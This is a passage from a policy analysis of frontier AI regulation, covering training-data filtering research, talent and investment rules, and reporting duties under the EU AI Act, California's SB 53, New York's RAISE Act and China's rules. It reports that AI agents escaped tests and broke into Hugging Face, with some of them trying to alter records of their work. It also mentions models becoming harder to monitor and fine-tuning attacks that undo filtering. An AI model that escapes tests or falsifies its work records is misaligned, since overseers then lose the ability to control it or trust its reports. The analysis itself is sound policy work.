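| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Two people cannot use the same computing power at once, and a chip's owner can cut off a user. But anyone can easily copy a dataset or a published method, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Skill is harder to measure than any of these, and civil liberties limit how far a government may monitor or direct skilled people.

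The ratings have held up fairly well since 2024, but the "high" rating for measuring compute applies to hardware, not to the operations used in a particular training run.

### Filtering dangerous text

Data are a poor target for regulation mainly because nobody can control them after publication. A developer can still choose what to train its model on, and can remove text about dangerous subjects before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such filtering leaves a lasting gap in a model's knowledge.

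Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Another language model listed terms from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses, and a program flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. In the final phase, a weaker version put back documents that a small classifier judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

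The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without answer choices, and their other abilities did not measurably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had filtered out. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

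The experiment tested only small models. By the usual formula, each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than one four-thousandth of California's threshold, and none could have helped much with a weapon. The questions covered fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models also answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could look up much of what filtering had removed from its training data. Adding a technique that scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics reduced this problem, but no defence worked against fine-tuning and supplied text together.

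Ten thousand steps is not much of an obstacle either. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could undo the filtering for less than $100 of computing. The text may cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the datasets and tests they relied on had cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore protects a published model mainly against people who lack the kind of data it removes.

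In Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment, the data withheld from the models were easy to get. They trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. This made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, but left them about as good at the rest. However, viral protein sequences are in public databases, and fine-tuning the largest model on the removed sequences restored its ability to predict viral proteins for $47 to $79 of chip time.

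Better methods may make it harder for a model to acquire knowledge that its developer tried to keep out. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the training compute. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also trained a model against medical text during pre-training. At a billion parameters, this model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had only had its data filtered. Both results come from small models, and neither concerns dangerous knowledge.

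Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier can catch 98% of hazardous documents only at a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. A company that sells to medical researchers would have good reason to object to a law that required such a filter.

A better rule would require developers of capable open-weight models to report what they filtered from the training data and how much fine-tuning it took to restore the skill that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering in 2025, but none gave precise details of what they removed or whether it worked. Reporting this would be a small burden for developers, and regulators would learn which methods are worth requiring.

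### Restricting a few datasets

If a lack of data is an attacker's main obstacle, a government could try to restrict access to the most dangerous data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes five "Biosecurity Data Levels". The lowest level contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest contains laboratory results on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity.

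One recommendation for the most sensitive data is to use trusted research environments, where approved scientists run their code on a secure computer and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already work this way with patient records. A model trained on high-hazard data would also have to stay in the environment, since its weights could contain the hazardous knowledge.

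Training data as a whole would be harder to regulate than a new set of laboratory measurements. A frontier model learns from tens of trillions of tokens, most of them harmless and many available from several sources. A regulator could require a summary of this data but could hardly approve its contents or recall any part of it. New laboratory measurements have a known creator, usually a funder, and a limited number of scientists who need them. Until someone publishes them, they would score much better than "low" for detectability and concentration.

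The proposal therefore makes the most sense for data that do not exist yet. In 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine knew of no dataset that could train a model to design an entirely new virus, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. Restrictions on virus sequences that are already public would do far less good, as the $79 repair shows.

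Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements matter more than sequences, because it is hard to predict from a genome alone how a virus will spread. They admit that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If those models keep improving, restricting the measurements will protect less. The restrictions also have a downside for public health, so Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. That exception would have to take effect within days to be useful.

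Synthetic data complicate both approaches. A developer that filters its web text can put the removed knowledge back by training on answers from an unfiltered model, so a filtering rule has to cover generated text too. Models can also produce substitutes for some restricted data, and Bloomfield and colleagues include computer-predicted structures of viral proteins in their second-lowest level. But a prediction of how a mutated virus will behave is less reliable than an experiment, so synthetic data probably weaken controls on laboratory results less than controls on text.

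Training on deliberately false synthetic data has not helped so far. O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite the hazardous documents to include errors, then trained models on the result. The trained models often scored higher on the hazardous questions afterwards.

### Who has the skills?

There is no register of people who can run a frontier training project, so researchers often count authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. This count can miss relevant people because companies publish little about their best models, and an engineer who keeps a huge cluster running may never write a paper.

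*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 59% of a sample of 675 NeurIPS authors worked at American institutions in 2019 and 11% at Chinese ones. By 2022 the shares were 42% and 28%. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* puts China's share of the world's top AI researchers at about 37%, though it may define "top" differently.

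American developers depend heavily on people from abroad. In 2019, only 31% of the sampled authors at US institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, while 27% had earned theirs in China. Non-citizens earn nearly half of AI-related doctorates in America, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025).

Most of the established Chinese researchers have stayed in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 who were working at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions six years later, while ten had moved to Chinese ones. Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, more than half of them at seven large technology firms. *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), from NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, found that fewer researchers were staying in the United States after their training. The two findings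 are compatible, since people with jobs and families in America may stay while new graduates leave or never come.

### Visas, foreign staff and whistleblowers

A government can use visas to attract researchers or to keep them out. Supporters of restrictions worry that foreign researchers will learn valuable methods at American laboratories and take them home, as some have done. Yang Zhilin, for example, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are now among the strongest with open weights.

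The effect of a restriction depends on when in a person's career it applies. Refusing a student a visa may prevent the transfer of knowledge, but it also turns away someone who would probably have stayed. Driving out a researcher with ten years' experience gives that experience to whichever country takes them in. Since 2018, visa delays and accusations of espionage, many of which collapsed, have put pressure on Chinese researchers to leave. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Sheehan and Zhuang do not attribute any particular departure to this pressure, and they say the reasons are often personal.

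Tighter visas would not have stopped DeepSeek either. Only about a quarter of DeepSeek's researchers had studied at US institutions, according to a Stanford study that Rogelberg (2026) describes in *Fortune*, so the other three-quarters apparently trained without attending an American university. Most of those who had studied in the US went back to China, which the study describes as a "one-way knowledge transfer" to China.

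Export-control law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if both people are in the same office in California, and an order in 2026 excluded foreign employees outright. A rule that vetted only the few people with access to model weights, regardless of nationality, would address theft more directly. Restrictions based on nationality would miss disloyal citizens. They could also remove a large share of the best researchers from a workforce like the one in the 2019 sample, and some of those researchers would go to competitors abroad.

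Employees can also help enforce the rules. They may see a falsified test result or an unreported model long before any inspector does. Sastry and colleagues point out that AI workers already have some influence over their employers, citing Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a US defence contract, after its staff protested. But an employee who could lose a career by speaking to a regulator will often keep quiet. Whistleblower protection makes retaliation illegal and can void contracts that forbid such reports.

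California's SB 53 protects employees whose job at a frontier developer is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on general employment law, which mostly protects people who report that someone has broken a law. An engineer among them who reports something dangerous but legal may have no protection. SB 53 also does not cover staff at laboratories too small to count as frontier developers, where an employee may be the regulator's only source of information.

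Whistleblower protection would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the OpenAI managers who could have acted did not understand what a colleague's team had seen. It is most useful when someone understands a danger and the company wants to hide it. Compared with visa restrictions, it costs little and does not drive people away.

### Development costs and investment

Sastry and colleagues did not rate capital, but it would score fairly well on their questions. Large investments are recorded in contracts, loan documents and audited accounts, though private companies need not publish these. A regulator can add up a company's total spending much more easily than it can decide how much of it went on AI. Keeping money from a developer is harder than tracking it, because another investor can often replace the one a government has blocked.

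Capital is also highly concentrated at the frontier. At the two prices used in the earlier cost examples, the 5 × 10^26 operations behind Grok 4 would cost about $350 million to $700 million for a single successful run, and a leading developer needs far more than one run. Epoch AI has estimated how much hardware each of the five largest American developers had at the end of 2025. Renting that much at $2 an hour would cost each developer between $11 billion and $30 billion a year. The real bills differ, because the estimates include chips that serve customers and Google owns its hardware, but very few companies could pay them.

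Developers need less money to build models just behind the frontier. Moonshot AI had raised more than a billion dollars by December 2025, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. That would be enough to rent the smallest of the five American fleets for only about five weeks, but it was enough to build models that many American start-ups now use.

High costs keep the number of frontier developers small enough that a regulator could assign staff to each one. These developers can also afford the paperwork. High costs make spending a workable test of which companies a rule should cover, because a company that spends billions cannot easily hide it from its auditors, and it would fall behind its competitors if it cut its research to escape the rule.

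### Outbound-investment rules

Governments can also restrict where capital goes. The US Outbound Investment Rule took effect in January 2025. According to the law firm Covington (2025), it prohibits some deals between "U.S. persons" and Chinese or Chinese-owned companies and requires investors to notify the government of others. For AI, these restrictions depend partly on training compute. The rule bans investment in companies developing models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and requires notice for those above 10^23.

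The rule places the legal duty on the investor, so it works even though the Chinese company is outside US jurisdiction. Before investing, an American fund has to find out what the company is building. The fund may not be able to verify the answer, since training compute is hard to check even in the United States.

Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in the COINS Act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The act will extend the rule to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while the Maduro regime lasts, Venezuela, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). It also adds high-performance computing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered, as Pillsbury notes. O'Melveny describes changes that should make compliance easier, including an exemption for very small deals and a possible public database of covered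 foreign companies. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write the regulations, according to HSF Kramer (2026).

The extra countries will make little difference because sanctions already block most American investment there, according to Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). The effect on China is less certain. The rule denies Chinese developers American money and the contacts and advice that come with it, but China's investors and government can also supply money. Chips are harder to replace, which is why the United States relies more on export controls.

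### A few rich developers and many followers

The cost of building the strongest models is rising, while the cost of matching an older one is falling. If better algorithms cut the cost threefold a year, matching a $700 million model would cost $78 million two years later. A sixfold annual cut would reduce that to $19 million. Once somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, a newcomer needs only enough money to fine-tune it.

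A single set of duties would be a poor fit for both the few companies at the frontier and the hundreds that follow them. Governments can justify close and expensive supervision of a whole frontier company, including its security, its internal models and its treatment of staff who raise concerns. The same supervision of the followers would overwhelm the regulator and force many of them to close, even though most build nothing dangerous.

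Developers behind the frontier need narrower rules, aimed at the few capabilities that stay dangerous however old the model is. These rules could require developers that publish weights to test whether cheap fine-tuning brings back hazardous biological knowledge. Laboratories that create the most sensitive pathogen data could be required to control access to it, and whistleblower protection could apply at AI developers of every size.

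Closely supervising the leading developers would also give governments advance notice of what many others will soon be able to build. If the cost of matching a $700 million model falls threefold each year, it will reach $10 million in almost four years, or in about two years and five months if it falls sixfold each year. When the first developer has to report tests that reveal a dangerous capability, the government has roughly that long to prepare, for instance by getting vulnerable software fixed or stockpiling vaccines. An open-weight release could cut that time to months. O'Brien and colleagues put the usual lag between closed and open models at only six to twelve months.

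## What must a covered developer do under the laws now in force?

Most of the duties that now apply to frontier developers require them to write something down and then publish it or send it to an official. A company that sells a leading model in Europe and the United States must already do this under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. China instead requires a company to complete a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public. The United States has no federal statute, and Congress is still debating whether one should replace the state laws.

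### Europe's duties for every general-purpose model

The EU AI Act has one set of duties for the developers, or "providers", of all general-purpose models and a second for those whose models pose systemic risk. The first set has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers must also tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a developer that releases a model under an open licence can skip some of the documentation but still needs the copyright policy and the summary. This exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

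The training summary must follow a Commission template. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* describes how providers use it to explain how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs from text and data mining and how they removed illegal material. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duties began. The Commission does not intend to check summaries against the underlying data, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel. A vague or incomplete summary could therefore go uncorrected for a long time unless an outsider had evidence against it.

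### Extra duties for systemic risk

Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Under Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, they must assess and reduce risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect both the model and the buildings and machines that hold it.

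A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in some of the detail that these phrases leave open. Companies can use adherence to the code as evidence of compliance. Under its safety chapter, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories must file a first incident report within two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. For other incidents, the limit can be up to 15 days. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that signatories must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

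BCLP attributes the two-day and five-day limits to the Act itself, but Article 55 only prohibits "undue delay". A company that doesn't sign the code still has every duty in Article 55, but it can argue about what counts as undue delay. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code, while Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not.

The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a formal request for information or gives a misleading answer, according to Mondaq.

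### What came of the August information requests

Before August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by May, OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to its Mythos model.

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* both reported the first formal requests on 26 August, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is probably too late. In one set of requests, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do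 with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

The other set of requests concerned copyright and training data, and went to companies that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions. Euractiv and Mondaq put this group at more than 30, whereas Borak gives the same figure for all the companies that received any request. Either way, compliance with one of the simplest duties in the Act was poor a year after that duty began. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers had published only a sketchy summary or none.

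The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 9 November, she told Portuguese journalists that every company had answered the safety questions and that her staff were analysing the replies, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

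Three days earlier, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, this time about models that had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

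Virkkunen's reasons for asking again are the most useful evidence so far about how incident reporting works. Both companies had filed reports, but she said the Commission still had no overall picture, had learned of some incidents from the press, and suspected that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A larger fine would not help much with the last problem, because a company cannot report incidents that its monitoring missed.

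In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen described formal investigations as only a possible next step, and the Commission does not appear to have opened one or fined anyone by late November. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups urge the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine models directly, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, it can check a company's answers mainly against the company's other documents.

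Its other sources include a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that build on someone else's model, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 and places more duties on large developers, meaning those above the revenue threshold. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of one. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

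Large developers must also publish a safety framework. It must explain how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies if so, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from its own use of the model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

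Every three months, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It may propose another reasonable schedule. The public does not see these summaries. In the public documents, a company can black out trade secrets or details that would endanger security, as long as it describes what it removed and why.

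Under SB 53, all frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue therefore has these duties but faces no fine under the law for breaching them.

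Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own framework and violates the statute if it departs from it. The law does not set how safe a model must be. This approach avoids writing today's safety methods into law, and it makes companies' formerly voluntary promises enforceable. But it also rewards vague drafting, because a company that promises less is less likely to violate its framework.

In February 2026, *Fortune* reported an early dispute over whether a developer had followed its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. Outsiders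 cannot easily determine what OpenAI meant, but the group could make its accusation only because the company had published a framework. The obvious remedy is for companies to write clearer frameworks.

### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face breach?

The incident that prompted the Commission's questions is a good test of these reporting duties, and it gives different results in different places.

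In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic reported their incidents, as Virkkunen confirmed to ECO, but it is less certain that the Act required them to. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. That exclusion could apply to the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole lifecycle, and Article 55 mentions risks from "development". The Commission's argument is stronger for a model that a company later sells in Europe than for one that never leaves the laboratory. Unless a court decides the point, companies that want good relations with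 the Commission will probably keep reporting.

California's definition of a critical safety incident, in the text published by Counsel Stack, is much narrower than the phrase suggests. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing public suggests that the break-in at Hugging Face came close to meeting any of these conditions.

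OpenAI might still have had to report the incident because of deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. Some of the agents looked for ways to alter the records of their work, and the exception for evaluations might not apply because OpenAI was testing hacking skills rather than deceit. It is arguable whether the duty applied, but if it did, the date of discovery would also matter. OpenAI disclosed the attack a day after connecting it to its agents, well within 15 days, but one of its teams had noticed some of the earlier misconduct weeks before.

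The federal FRONTIER Act would treat this incident differently. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the Act's definition includes loss of control and unauthorised access to weights even if no one is hurt. That change would matter far more here than a shorter deadline.

### New York, Illinois and the question of auditors

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to the California law. As amended, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers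 and publish annual reports. The department is a sensible choice to enforce rules about company procedures, since much of its existing work is examining banks' procedures.

New York's 72-hour reporting limit is a fifth of California's 15 days. A company that has reported an event to New York gains nothing by waiting another 12 days to report it to California, so New York's deadline may become the practical one for both states.

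Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an annual independent audit, which begins in 2028 under SB 315. California asks a large developer to explain how it uses outside evaluators but does not require it to hire any. An auditor could check whether the company followed its framework, for example by comparing the date of a safety test with the date of release, which outsiders cannot do from a published document alone. Checking compliance would not show whether the framework itself was adequate.

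An audit is also worth little if the developer can choose a friendly auditor, and two California bills introduced in 2025 tried to address this problem. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813 proposed that the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence if sued for injury or damage. As introduced, neither bill required frontier developers to undergo an audit. The incentive in SB 813 was also risky, because people harmed by a certified model would have borne some of the losses from a certifier's mistake.

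### China's assessment before launch

China regulates AI services offered to the public more than the models behind them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal use. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots.

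Developers submit the filing to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Separate rules on algorithms require it to describe the provider, the service and the type of algorithm. Developers of generative models usually need approval before they launch, so the filing works more like a licence application.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, described the assessment in a technical document issued in February 2024. Inspectors check a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also run automated checks, such as keyword searches, on a random sample of at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. The company also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When testers put 1,000 of them to the model, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The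 model must also decline at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

These requirements are more exact than any in the Western laws, but they mostly measure risks other than dangerous capabilities. The document's list of 31 risks begins with content that threatens the state or the socialist system, then covers discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. A model could pass while being very good at hacking. China's rules do show that a government can make developers sample their training data and meet numerical pass marks before launch, which companies elsewhere might dismiss as impractical.

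Under the Interim Measures, regulators penalize violations using China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

### The duties compared

| Rule | Who | Main duties | When | Maximum penalty | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | Since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Release and after |
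| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Incidents "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | As above | Release and after; development and internal use disputed |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Transparency reports and incident reports; for large developers, also a framework and internal-use summaries | Incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk; internal-use summaries every three months | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Internal use and release |
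| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety protocols, incident reports | From January 2027; incidents in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Internal use and release |
| China's Interim Measures | Public generative AI services | Security assessment, algorithm filing, lawful training data | Before launch, in practice | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | Training data and release |

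None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before it starts a training run. Some governments have, or want, the power to halt a model, but that power is separate from these routine duties.

### The White House accord

The main federal instrument is a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and *Forbes*, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, and Trump said he would appoint someone to supervise the arrangement.

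The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its promise of an outside auditor goes beyond what California requires, and the accord covers companies in every state. But a signatory that dismissed its auditor would face no penalty under the accord, and it does not bind developers that never signed.

### Should federal law replace the state laws?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can forbid states to legislate on a subject. This is called preemption. Developers and their allies in Congress argue that 50 sets of rules would be wasteful for products sold nationwide, and that catastrophic risks are a national concern. Opponents reply that Congress has repeatedly failed to act, so blocking the states could leave the country with no rules.

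Federal efforts to block state AI laws have not succeeded so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The order puts pressure on states but cannot repeal their laws.

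Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, their protections for children and control over what their own agencies buy. Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the bill summary's reference to "new" obligations might let those states argue that laws already passed survive.

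In return, the federal duties would be heavier. Large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit, and a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for their frameworks. California leaves those requirements almost entirely to the company. The very largest developers would have to retain an independent, government-licensed verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records at any time. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a company that published a required document 30 days late could owe $30 million. In California, it could owe $1 million if the delay counted as one violation. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and help enforce the law.

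The strongest complaint against the original bill is therefore that it would prevent states from responding with stricter rules if the federal rules later turned out to be inadequate or a later administration declined to enforce them properly. The three state laws show how useful the freedom to set stricter rules can be, since New York shortened California's reporting deadline and Illinois added audits.

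*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's new version, outlined on 19 November, would preempt only less stringent state laws and leave stricter ones in force. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

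Under this approach, federal law would set a minimum standard. If Congress chose a seven-day limit for incident reports, New York's 72-hour limit would remain in force, but California's 15-day limit would be preempted. Companies would lose much of the uniformity they wanted from preemption. Courts would also have to decide what "less stringent" means when a state law is stricter in one respect and weaker in another, such as a law with a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. Comparing the laws duty by duty would be simpler than ranking whole statutes, but it would leave developers with a mixture of state and federal rules.

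The November elections improved the prospects for a bill on Trahan's terms. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. Those majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a law that keeps stricter state rules would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Any bill that has not passed by January must start again in the new Congress.

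## When may a government stop a model from being built, used or released?

The federal government has already restricted access to frontier models once, without new legislation from Congress. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which controls most exports of commercial technology, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the National Law Review (2026), which calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

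### The June 2026 directive

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5, with extra safeguards, to the public that week and limited Mythos 5 to a small group because of its hacking capabilities. When the order arrived, Anthropic disabled both for every customer instead of sorting customers by nationality. Sorting would have been difficult because a company may have built the model into software that foreign employees use without logging in to Anthropic's service. The National Law Review warned that such indirect use could also count as an export. Anthropic's older models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

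Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. The company understood that officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to questions.

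Anthropic objected that one narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It did not object to the government having such a power, but it wanted a statute to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly told MeriTalk that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but that it should protect such decisions from "impulse and political favoritism".

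Carson had a reason to raise favouritism. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop working with the company, and the Defense Secretary labelled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. No public evidence shows that this dispute led to the June order. But the government does not appear to have published the directive, its evidence or its reasons for lifting the controls, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger was real, whether Anthropic fixed something, or whether officials changed their minds.

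Export control was also a strange tool for the problem, because it restricts who may receive a technology rather than requiring the technology to be safe. An American criminal could have exploited a failure of Fable 5's safeguards as easily as a foreign criminal, yet the order, as Anthropic described it, did not restrict American users. Anthropic would also have had little chance of a quick hearing, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution, but that is harder to prove than that officials got the facts wrong.

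### The proposed powers

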